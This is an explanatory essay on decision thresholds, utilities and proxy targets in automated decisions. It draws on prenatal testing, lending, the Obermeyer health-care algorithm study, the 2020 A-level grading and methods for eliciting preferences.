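# Building what people value into automated decisions in medicine, commerce, transport and education

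## Why a predicted risk is not yet a decision

Hospitals, lenders, employers, online shops and schools use statistical models to estimate how likely something is, such as a patient having a disease, a borrower defaulting or a pupil dropping out. An automated decision system attaches an action to the estimate, such as a further test, a refused loan or a call to the pupil's parents. The estimate comes from records of past cases. The right action also depends on how good or bad each possible result would be for the people concerned, which someone has to specify because records of who fell ill or defaulted do not contain it.

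In his Harvard Data Science Review essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2019), Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes facing this problem as an expectant father. An ultrasound showed white spots around the heart of the fetus. A geneticist told the couple that the spots were markers for Down syndrome and that their risk was now 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus with a needle, would show whether the fetus had the syndrome, but it carried a roughly 1 in 300 risk of losing the pregnancy.

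Jordan went to find out where the 1 in 20 came from. Researchers in the United Kingdom had established the link between spots and Down syndrome about a decade earlier, using a scanner with a coarser image than the one in his wife's clinic. The finer machine, he concluded, was probably picking up noise. When he put this to the geneticist, she said it would explain why the clinic had begun to see more such diagnoses once the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and his wife gave birth to a healthy girl. (That outcome proves little by itself. Had the 1 in 20 been correct, 19 couples in 20 would have had the same good news.)

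Jordan was troubled that many other couples must have heard the same figure, and that some of them must have lost healthy pregnancies to a needless test. He blamed a medical system that used measurements from one place and time in another without tracking whether they still applied. Nothing in his education had taught him how to build systems on that scale that combine inference, decisions and "human utilities". He wrote that medicine, commerce, transportation and education all needed principles for designing such systems.

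The spots have since lost most of their importance. Oyelese, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci*, report them in 4% to 7% of fetuses with normal chromosome counts, and their figures imply that a spot with no other finding multiplies the odds of Down syndrome by only about 1.5 to 3. Since 2011 doctors have also had a test that analyses fragments of DNA in the mother's blood and detects over 99% of cases. After a low-risk result and a normal detailed scan, Oyelese and colleagues would treat an isolated spot as a normal variant that doctors need not routinely mention. The estimated risk from the needle has changed less. *Foetal loss after chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis in twin pregnancies* cites a pooled estimate of 0.35% for single pregnancies, very close to 1 in 300.

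### Prediction and decision

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the user guide for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, uses rain to distinguish prediction from decision. Estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical problem, but the decision to take an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet, so two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably decide differently.

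The builders of an automated system collect data and fit a model, the model produces a probability for each new case, a rule turns that probability into an action, and the action affects someone. The geneticist gave the couple a probability and the risk of the test, but nobody gave them a way to weigh one against the other.

Probabilities and values are best kept separate until they are weighed together, because mixing them causes confusion. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) identifies two examples. One is wishful thinking, where an event seems likelier because it would be welcome. The other is assuming that recognising a condition must be especially valuable because the condition is rare; it may be, but rarity is no evidence of that.

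For the weighing to be correct, the probability has to be calibrated, meaning that the predicted risk matches how often the event happens among cases given that risk. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states that, of 100 subjects with a predicted probability of x%, close to x should have the disease. If couples hear "1 in 20" and only one in a thousand such fetuses has Down syndrome, the figure is badly miscalibrated, however carefully the original researchers worked.

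A model can be calibrated in one clinic and miscalibrated in the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old scanner showed spots in 1% of unaffected fetuses and 20% of those with Down syndrome. A spot then multiplies the odds of Down syndrome by 20. If a sharper scanner also picks up meaningless spots in both groups, raising the figures to 10% and 27%, a spot multiplies the odds by only 2.7, even though the fetuses and the condition are the same.

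Statisticians can correct for some shifts of this kind with arithmetic. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for updating a model's probabilities when a condition becomes more or less common. The formula works only if affected and unaffected cases each look the way they did before. A new scanner changes how they look, so the clinic would have needed new data from it.

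*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system for reading mammograms, first on 115,973 past images from five British screening services and then in a trial deployment at 12 sites, where its output did not affect care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system's threshold needed recalibration. The abstract does not give the cause, but it may be the equipment. *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (2025) cites evidence that small changes in image processing, hardly visible to the eye, can alter how well such software performs.

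### Utilities and the costs of error

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone, used to compare choices whose results are uncertain. It may stand for money, months of life, quality of life or some mixture. Take one affected person (the person the decision is about), one condition that may or may not be present, and one action that the decision-maker, the body that sets and runs the rule, may or may not take. There are four possible outcomes, each with its own utility:

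| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U_TP (true positive) | U_FP (false positive) |
| Do not act | U_FN (false negative) | U_TN (true negative) |

A false positive means acting on a condition that is absent, and a false negative means failing to act on one that is present. The cost of each error is the utility lost by acting wrongly, compared with acting rightly on the same person:

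c_FN = U_TP − U_FN

c_FP = U_TN − U_FP

Both costs should be positive. Elkan points out that if one of them is not, the best policy is to treat everybody alike, so a model is of no use.

Such a table is easy to fill in incorrectly. In Elkan's example, a well-known set of German credit data comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. The 5 is money lost and the 1 is profit forgone, so the entries do not share a baseline. Suppose one bank has one customer in each of the table's four cells, and another lends to four customers who all repay. The first loses 4 units and the second gains 4, a difference of 8, whereas the published costs give a difference of 6. The error does not change which loans a bank should refuse, because that depends only on the difference in cost between right and wrong treatment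 of the same customer. But it would mislead anyone who used the totals to compare two groups of customers.

### Deriving the decision threshold

Let p be the calibrated probability that the condition is present. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For acting, it is

p × U_TP + (1 − p) × U_FP

and for not acting,

p × U_FN + (1 − p) × U_TN

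Acting is at least as good as not acting when the first quantity is no smaller than the second. Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in 1 − p on the other gives

p × (U_TP − U_FN) ≥ (1 − p) × (U_TN − U_FP)

The brackets are the two costs of error, so the condition is simply

p × c_FN ≥ (1 − p) × c_FP

On the left is the expected loss from holding back, on the right the expected loss from going ahead. Adding p × c_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs leaves the rule:

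act when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Doctors had this result well before machine learning took it up. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived it in the 1970s, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write their version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. B is c_FN and H is c_FP, so the two formulas are the same. (B here is a property of one treatment. The later measure called net benefit, which scores a whole model, is a different quantity.)

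If the two costs are equal, the threshold is c/(c + c), or 0.5. Anyone who acts at 0.5 is therefore treating a false positive and a false negative as equally bad, often without having thought about it, because 0.5 is the default. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which counts every mistake the same, and Elkan notes that the classifiers they produce implicitly use 0.5. The scikit-learn library hard-codes that threshold for models that output probabilities, though its guide calls such defaults "not ideal for most use cases".

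| How bad a false negative is, relative to a false positive | Act at or above |
|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 0.80 |
| Equally bad | 0.50 |
| 4 times as bad | 0.20 |
| 9 times as bad | 0.10 |
| 49 times as bad | 0.02 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged, and only the ratio has to be estimated. The low thresholds in the table are realistic. In the example in scikit-learn's guide, the best threshold by an insurance company's own measure of value is about 0.02. With fixed costs and calibrated probabilities, that would mean a miss was 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

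A low threshold means acting even when the predicted problem is probably absent. Elkan's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. In his example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. The refusal annoys the customer, but if the payment were fraudulent, the bank would bear the whole loss.

### A more accurate model that does worse

When some errors are worse than others, accuracy is not a safe guide to which model to use. Dyrland and colleagues give the example of an invented factory that sorts electronic components into long-lasting and short-lived ones, for use in two kinds of device. Classifier A sorts 62% of components correctly and classifier B 75%, so the developers recommend B. The manager tries both and finds that A earns 3.5 units of money per component, while B loses 3.5.

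One kind of mistake explains this result. Putting a short-lived component in a device that needs a long-lasting one causes severe damage and loses the factory 335, whereas sorting it correctly would have earned 165, so the mistake costs 500. Sorting a long-lasting component wrongly loses 35 instead of earning 15, so it costs 50. Per hundred components, B makes 18 of the expensive mistakes and 7 of the cheap ones, while A makes 15 and 23. B makes 13 fewer mistakes overall, but its three extra expensive mistakes cost 1,500, while the 16 cheap ones it avoids would have cost 800.

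If the factory had calibrated probabilities, the threshold formula would give 50/(50 + 500), or one in eleven, so the manager should treat a component as short-lived once the chance that it is reaches about 9%. Dyrland and colleagues then replace the money with months of life and the components with two types of tumour, keeping the gaps between the numbers the same. In this version, the less accurate classifier gives patients about seven more months of life on average.

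### What the rule takes for granted

The threshold rule rests on the claim that a rational person maximises expected utility. Dyrland and colleagues regard this as mathematically settled, because anyone whose choices meet some basic consistency requirements must be acting as if they were maximising expected utility. But according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have made little use of the threshold model, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they act on, and because people often violate expected utility theory. Some researchers have responded by rebuilding the model around regret.

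That mismatch is evidence about how doctors behave, but it does not show whether the doctors or the thresholds are mistaken. Djulbegovic and colleagues suspect that part of the trouble is misuse of the formula. In their example, a patient who has had a blood clot may take a drug that prevents another but can cause bleeding. An analyst who uses the chance of another clot as the probability and also includes the harm of that clot in the utility counts the same event twice. The researchers avoid this by treating the patient's tendency to clot as certain and asking how high the risk of a new clot must be to justify the drug. That threshold is the drug's risk of harm, divided by the proportion of clots it prevents, and multiplied by how bad the patient considers that harm relative to a clot.

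A hypothetical drug prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. For someone who thinks a bleed and a clot are equally bad, the drug is worth taking above a clot risk of 2.5%. For someone who thinks a bleed is three times as bad, the threshold is 7.5%, even though the medical evidence is the same. Many guidelines class a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone calculated these levels. A "high risk" label that triggers treatment is a decision threshold, so it includes an unstated judgment about how bad bleeding is compared with a clot.

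Tests can also do harm. To account for this, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease instead of one in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only when the probability lies between them.

### The ultrasound case

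Amniocentesis is a test of this kind, and its main harm can fall on any pregnancy, whether or not the fetus has Down syndrome. Let m be the harm, to the parents, of losing the pregnancy. Let b be the value to them of what the test tells them when the condition is present, whether they would use the knowledge to prepare or to decide about continuing. To keep the sum short, suppose that a negative result is worth nothing to them. (Reassurance is worth something to most people, and counting it would favour the test.)

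The test then brings an expected gain of p × b and an expected loss of m/300. The parents should choose it when

p × b > m/300

This is the same threshold rule in a different form. The harm of testing an unaffected pregnancy is m/300. The harm of failing to test an affected one is b − m/300, because the parents miss the information but also avoid the needle. The two harms add up to b, so the threshold is m/(300 × b).

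At the geneticist's figure of 1 in 20, the condition becomes b/20 > m/300, which holds whenever m is less than 15 times b. Parents should refuse the test only if they find losing the pregnancy more than 15 times as bad as the information is good. To illustrate a lower risk, if the true figure were 1 in 1,000, which Contemporary OB/GYN gives for a young woman before screening, the condition would become b/1,000 > m/300, and the test would make sense only if m were less than 0.3 times b. If the spot is informative and triples the odds, the top of the range that Oyelese and colleagues report, the limit rises to about 0.9 times b.

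If 3,000 couples have the test, about ten lose the pregnancy because of it. The test identifies 150 affected fetuses if each couple's risk is 1 in 20, and three if it is 1 in 1,000.

A wrong probability can lead parents to the wrong decision even when they are clear about what they value. A couple for whom m is five times b should accept the test at 1 in 20 and refuse it at 1 in 1,000. If they are told 1 in 20 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000, they will reason correctly and still run a risk that, given their own values, they should have refused.

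A wrong utility also leads to wrong decisions, even when the probability is right. Suppose a clinic offers amniocentesis to everyone whose risk exceeds 1 in 300, the chance that the test causes a miscarriage. That rule is correct for parents who consider a miscarriage (m) and the birth of an affected child (b) equally bad, but *Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome* (2002) found that women who want prenatal diagnosis do not consider the two outcomes equivalent. A couple with a true risk of 1 in 20, for whom m is 20 times b, should decline a test that the clinic's rule recommends. Another couple, with a risk of 1 in 1,000 and an m only a tenth of b, should have a test that the rule denies them. A new study on the new scanner would have corrected the 1 in 20, but it would not have measured m or b.

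Doctors have used calculations like this to counsel real parents. *The amniocentesis decision* (1987) describes counselling 840 people with a decision model that included the risk of miscarriage, the mother's age and diagnostic errors. Their stated values differed enormously. A doctor has time in a consultation to draw out one couple's values, but a system that handles thousands of cases a day needs them in advance.

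The builders of an automated decision system have to settle whose interests count and what the model should predict. They then find out how much those people value each outcome, by asking them or by studying their choices, and combine the values of people who disagree. Next they build these combined values into the system, either while training the model or when each decision is made. Finally, they test whether the model improves decisions on paper, and then whether people are better off once it is running.

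## Choosing whose interests count and what the model should predict

To fill in a table of utilities, one must first list the actions the decision-maker can take, the outcomes that may follow and the people they affect. For a loan, the shortest list has two actions (grant or refuse), two outcomes (the applicant repays or defaults) and two parties (the lender and the applicant). The two parties value the same outcomes differently, so each needs a separate table.

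### Two tables for one loan

The lender's figures below keep the five-to-one cost ratio from the German credit data that Elkan discusses. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) uses the applicant's figures, which are illustrative, not measured.

| | Lender's utility | Applicant's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, and the applicant repays | +1 | +10 |
| Granted, and the applicant defaults | −5 | −5 |
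| Refused, but would have repaid | 0 | −1 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 0 | 0 |

Here a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. The lender loses 5 from the first mistake and 1 from the second, so it should lend when the chance of repayment is at least 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%, according to the threshold formula. The applicant also loses 5 from the first mistake but loses 11 from the second, because an applicant who is refused misses out on the 10 that the loan would have brought and loses a further 1. The threshold that serves applicants is therefore 5/(5 + 11), or about 31%.

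The columns use different units, profit and personal welfare, but each threshold depends only on the ratio of costs within its own column.

When the chance of repayment is above 83%, both parties want the loan to go ahead. Below 31%, both are better off without it, since the applicant would probably default and end up worse off. Between those thresholds, the applicant gains on average but the lender loses. For example, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would gain 4.6 on average, and the lender would lose 1.4. They disagree about who should carry the risk when repayment is uncertain. If they knew in advance whether the applicant would repay, they would agree on whether to make the loan, because both benefit from a repaid loan and are harmed by a default.

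Adding actions to the list can reduce the conflict. If a public fund covered four of the five units that the lender loses on a default, the lender's threshold would fall to 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Taxpayers would then bear part of the loss, so they would need a column too.

### Drawing the trade-off curve

A lender that lowers its threshold gives up profit to make applicants better off. In a hypothetical example, 500 people apply for loans, in five groups of 100 whose chances of repayment are 98%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%.

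| Lowest chance of repayment accepted | Lender's total | Applicants' total, compared with refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | +88 | +1,068 |
| 90% | +128 | +2,008 |
| 80% | +108 | +2,788 |
| 60% | −32 | +3,248 |
| 30% | −352 | +3,228 |

The first and last rows are poor choices because, for each, another row is better for both sides. The middle three form the trade-off curve, where one side can gain only if the other loses. Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that a more elaborate rule would not help. Within one group of applicants, a single cut-off on the probability of repayment is the best rule for the lender at any given average utility to the applicants.

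The main curve in both 2026 papers is slightly different and plots the lender's utility against fairness between groups of applicants. Gupta and colleagues assign the fairness score to a "social planner", in effect a regulator. An egalitarian planner scores fairness by the gap between the groups' average utilities, while a Rawlsian one (after the philosopher John Rawls) scores it only by how well the worst-off group does.

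To draw the curve, Gupta and colleagues train a model to predict repayment and then keep it fixed. They try 100 thresholds for each group, calculate the lender's and the planner's utility for every combination, and keep the combinations that no other beats on both. With separate thresholds for men and women in the German credit data, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian planner. For the same applicants and predictions, closing the gap completely, as the egalitarian planner would like, left the lender with less than 75%.

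Someone still has to choose a point on the curve. In the invented example, accepting the 80% group means the lender loses 20 units and applicants gain 780, but the data include no exchange rate between the two units. A later section covers the separate problem of combining different people's values. The utilities are also open to dispute, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. If a default harmed an applicant by 20 instead of 5, the applicants' threshold would rise to about 65%, and the row that accepts the 60% group would drop off the curve.

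Some points on the curve would be hard to defend. In one example from Wilms and Heitz, the decision-maker gains 1 from a correct acceptance and loses 0.5 from a wrong one, while the affected person gains or loses 1. Along most of the curve, the best rule for one of the two groups accepts people whose chance of success is *below* a cut-off and rejects those most likely to succeed. This narrows the gap between the groups by making the better-off group worse off, while reducing the decision-maker's gain as little as possible.

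Gupta and colleagues find that granting some loans at random, mostly to people near the threshold, can improve the curve, whereas Wilms and Heitz prove that the best rules need no randomness if each group can have its own threshold. These results seem to conflict, probably because Gupta and colleagues compare lotteries only with rules that accept people above a cut-off, while Wilms and Heitz also allow rules that accept people below one. A lottery may still be useful to a lender that rejects rules that accept people below a cut-off as indefensible, or to one that has to apply the same rule to every group, since the proof does not cover that case.

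### Predicting spending in place of illness

Banks have records of repayment, which is at least close to what a lender cares about. Many other decision-makers have no record of what matters, so they train the model on a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used.

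The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could see the algorithm's inputs and outputs and what happened to the patients afterwards, which is unusual for a commercial product. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of predicted spending and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

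At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score. To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

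The algorithm predicted spending well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles in getting to care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because equally sick Black patients did cost less, a more accurate forecast of spending would have left the bias in place.

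The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all spending in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
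| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of the three models, the one that best identified expensive patients was the worst at identifying sick ones. If the developers had chosen a model by how well it predicted spending, they would have picked the one that served patients least well.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed only the model's target, replacing it with an index that combined predicted health and predicted spending. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

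That figure describes who gets a high score, and nobody had yet shown that patients became healthier. The new target also has a weakness. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, and people who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses. Spending made some sense as the original target because the health system runs these programmes partly to save money, but it was a poor measure of what patients wanted.

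Researchers have since looked for ways to detect such a target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool called AEquity, tested on the same choice among total spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions. It could identify the target that produced the least bias from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A hospital could therefore run the check before building a full model, provided someone has already thought of a better target and recorded it.

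### The 2020 A-level grades

In March 2020, because of COVID-19, the government cancelled that summer's A-levels, the school-leaving exams on which most university places in England depend. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to arrange grades without exams. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) lists its first aim as giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved. The education secretary had also told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years.

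Schools sent in a grade for every student in every subject and ranked the students within each subject. If Ofqual had awarded those grades, the share at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Ofqual used a statistical model instead. For each subject at each school, the model took the school's past results and adjusted them for how well its current students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. This determined how many of each grade the school would get, and the model assigned them in the order of the teachers' ranking. The teachers' proposed grades mattered only where a school had few students in a subject.

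Suppose a school's past results implied one A* among its 20 mathematics students. The student the teachers ranked second would get an A at best, however well she would have done in the exam.

Ofqual recognised that a grade that was too low could stop a student from moving on, and that this was a reason to be generous. It weighed this against the interests of students from the years before and after, who would compete with the 2020 group for places and jobs, and of universities that rely on stable results. It decided to hold the national totals roughly steady and to be lenient where the method allowed. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) told schools that it had put fairness to students ahead of precise statistical alignment "where appropriate", and warned that a substantial number of students would have at least one grade adjusted.

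The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that schools had proposed and raised about 2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, and that in tests on 2019 data the model was accurate to within one grade for over 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. Those are reasonable figures for a forecast, but a student whose university offer required an A could lose the place by getting a B.

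Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports adjustments of similar size across socio-economic groups overall, though the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students at A and A* and for poorer students at lower grades. The model relied more on teachers' grades, which were generally optimistic, where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years. Small A-level classes are more common in fee-paying schools, which therefore tended to gain. Strong candidates at schools with weak records were most at risk from the method. Later that year, Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) announced a report on how the regulator had tried to identify students for whom the model might be unreliable.

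Students received their results on 13 August and protested. Four days later the authorities gave way, and each student received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The government had no better way to predict exam results than before, but it had changed its mind about whose interests came first. The new decision disadvantaged the people whom Ofqual had been trying to protect. Tes' *GCSEs 2020* (2021) reports a later Ofqual finding that teachers' grades were half a grade higher on average than GCSE and A-level grades had been.

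### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that cases like these are typical. They call the practice predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They examined eight consequential systems, in fields including criminal justice, hiring and lending, and concluded that the same objections applied to all eight and would not be easily resolved by redesign.

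One of these objections is that the target does not match what people care about. Another is that predicting what will happen is different from predicting what an action would change. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which scored job seekers by their prospects of finding work. Women, older people and disabled people got lower scores, which reduced their access to support. But poor prospects do not show that support would not help someone, and may be a reason to offer more of it. The American health systems made the opposite unsupported assumption, that the neediest patients would benefit most.

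Wang and colleagues also argue that many individual futures are hard to predict, that models tend to work less well for some groups than others, and that people often have no real way to contest the result. They say developers should have to prove that a system does no harm before anyone uses it.

The usual reply is that the people these systems replace also make mistakes and have objectives that nobody wrote down. For example, in the research that Ofqual reviewed, about half of teachers' estimated grades were correct, a third were too high and a sixth too low. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day, which was not what they had been asked to predict. In 2011, teachers' estimates put 77% of one exam board's GCSE English students at grade C or above, but only 65% achieved it. Ofqual thought the high stakes attached to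 a C, for schools as well as students, had probably widened the gap.

Doctors did little to correct the algorithm's under-selection of Black patients for the health-care programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the programme had picked those the researchers' own model expected to be sickest. This is imperfect evidence about unaided human judgment, because the doctors were choosing from a list that the algorithm had already sorted.

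The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that dropping a model makes a decision fair. It does not show that any particular model is better than the people it replaces. That takes a direct comparison, and Wang and colleagues are right that developers should produce it. A written target has one advantage over a private motive, which is that outsiders can find it and ask for a different one, as happened with the health-care software. But finding the problem there took data that few researchers ever get, and until then the same mistake had affected patients across the country.

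The objections are also stronger against some actions than others. Baumann and colleagues worked with Allegheny County in Pennsylvania on a system that helps officials decide whom to approach with an offer of rental assistance. A mistake can waste scarce money and leave out someone in greater need, but it does not send anyone to jail or take away a university place.

### Judging a proxy target

These questions help to establish whether a target stands for something that people value:

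1. If the model predicted the target perfectly, would acting on it give the affected people what they need? A perfect forecast of spending would still have passed over sick patients.
2. What else moves the number? Spending also depends on access to care, and a calculated grade depended on how earlier students at the school had done.
3. Among people with the same score, is one group worse off on a more direct measure, such as laboratory results?
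4. Does a high score show that the action would help this person, or only that things are likely to go badly?
5. Has anyone added another objective, such as a fixed total, that can override the right answer for an individual? Who benefits from it?
6. How do the people who make the decision now perform on the same measure?
7. Can an affected person find out what the target is and challenge the result?

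## Asking people what outcomes are worth to them

Once the decision-maker has settled on the people, actions and outcomes, each cell of the utility table still needs a number. A lender can take some of these numbers from its accounts. There are no accounts or prices for a year of pain or a lost pregnancy, so researchers ask people structured questions, a practice called elicitation. Most of the questions require respondents to weigh an outcome against some sacrifice, because calling it "very bad" doesn't compare it with anything.

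### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

The standard gamble measures how bad a condition is by the risk of death a person would run to escape it. An interviewer might say: "You will have frequent headaches for the rest of your life. A treatment would cure you with probability p and otherwise kill you immediately. Would you take it?" The interviewer moves p up and down until the respondent finds the two options equally good. *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement* describes this procedure in detail. With death at 0 and full health at 1, the treatment has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which equals p. A respondent who finds the options equally good at p = 0.8 therefore gives life with headaches a utility of 0.8.

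The answer can be used directly in the threshold formula because both rest on expected utility. But according to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, people have difficulty with probabilities and may dislike risk for its own sake. Someone who dreads dying on the operating table may insist on a probability of 0.95, which then reflects fear of the gamble as well as dislike of the headaches.

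The time trade-off avoids probabilities. The interviewer offers ten years with headaches or a shorter life in full health, and varies the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. In the example in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, the respondent finds seven healthy years equally good, so the utility of living with headaches is 7/10, or 0.7. For a brief illness, the trade can be in days. *Health Preferences in Transition* describes a survey that asked people whether they would give up two days at the end of life to avoid a bout of COVID-19. The number of days then rose to four after a yes or fell to one after a no.

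Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. For them, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones, as *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* explains. If a respondent thinks four healthy years alone would be as good as that whole sequence, the ten bad years have cancelled out six good ones, and the state's utility is (4 − 10)/10, or −0.6. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* used this method with 1,200 adults to produce values meant for real health-care decisions. The worst state in the EQ-5D-5L, a scoring system for health states, had a value of −0.567.

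Dividing the years by ten is correct only if people care equally about every year. Someone who cares little about the distant future will give up later years too readily, which makes the condition look worse than it is to them. Loss aversion has the opposite effect, because people who hate giving anything up will trade away too few years and make the condition look milder. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, note that the resulting values are suspected to be too high overall.

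### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, people are repeatedly asked only which of two options they prefer. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, drew on one in which people with a history of cancer chose between treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. A typical question might offer a choice between treatment A, with three years of expected survival at a cost of $10,000, and treatment B, with two and a half years at $2,000.

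No single answer yields a utility. The analyst fits a weight to each feature so that the weights reproduce the pattern of choices as well as possible, usually with the formula

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

where V is the weighted sum of an option's features. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8 for each year of survival and −0.05 for each $1,000. A's extra half-year then adds 0.4, its extra $8,000 takes away 0.4, and the model expects respondents to split evenly. Dividing one weight by the other values a year of survival at $16,000.

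Each question is easier than a gamble with death, but respondents have to keep several features in mind, and tired or confused people choose partly at random, which shrinks all the weights by the same proportion. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) warns that differences in consistency between groups can be mistaken for differences in values. If a second group has weights of 0.4 and −0.025, the ratio still gives a value of $16,000 for a year, but its members choose an extra year at no extra cost only 60% of the time, compared with 69% in the first group, so they seem to care less about survival. Analysts should therefore compare groups by their ratios.

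### False alarms and misses

The threshold formula depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two errors, so the quickest approach is to ask people for that ratio directly: "How many healthy people would you send for a needless biopsy to avoid missing one cancer?" An answer of nine puts the threshold at 10%.

People do not seem to have this number ready. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people a question of this kind just after a session spent thinking about cancer diagnosis. All ten knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They also wanted a description of what each mistake would mean for a patient, financially and emotionally. That seems a fair request, since a false alarm could lead to anything from a second blood test to an operation.

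The session had used an indirect method called metric elicitation. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method to recover the ratio from people's choices between classifiers. Suppose that, per 100 patients, one system misses three cancers and raises four false alarms, while another misses two and raises ten. Anyone who prefers the second accepts six more false alarms to avoid one miss, so they consider a miss at least six times as bad as a false alarm. The next pair of systems tests a higher ratio.

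The pairs come from a single model run at different thresholds. If the user's preferences follow a fixed ratio, satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. Comparing neighbouring thresholds therefore shows on which side the peak lies. Four comparisons halve the range left to search. With the stopping point Ali and colleagues chose, five such rounds, or at most 20 comparisons, were enough.

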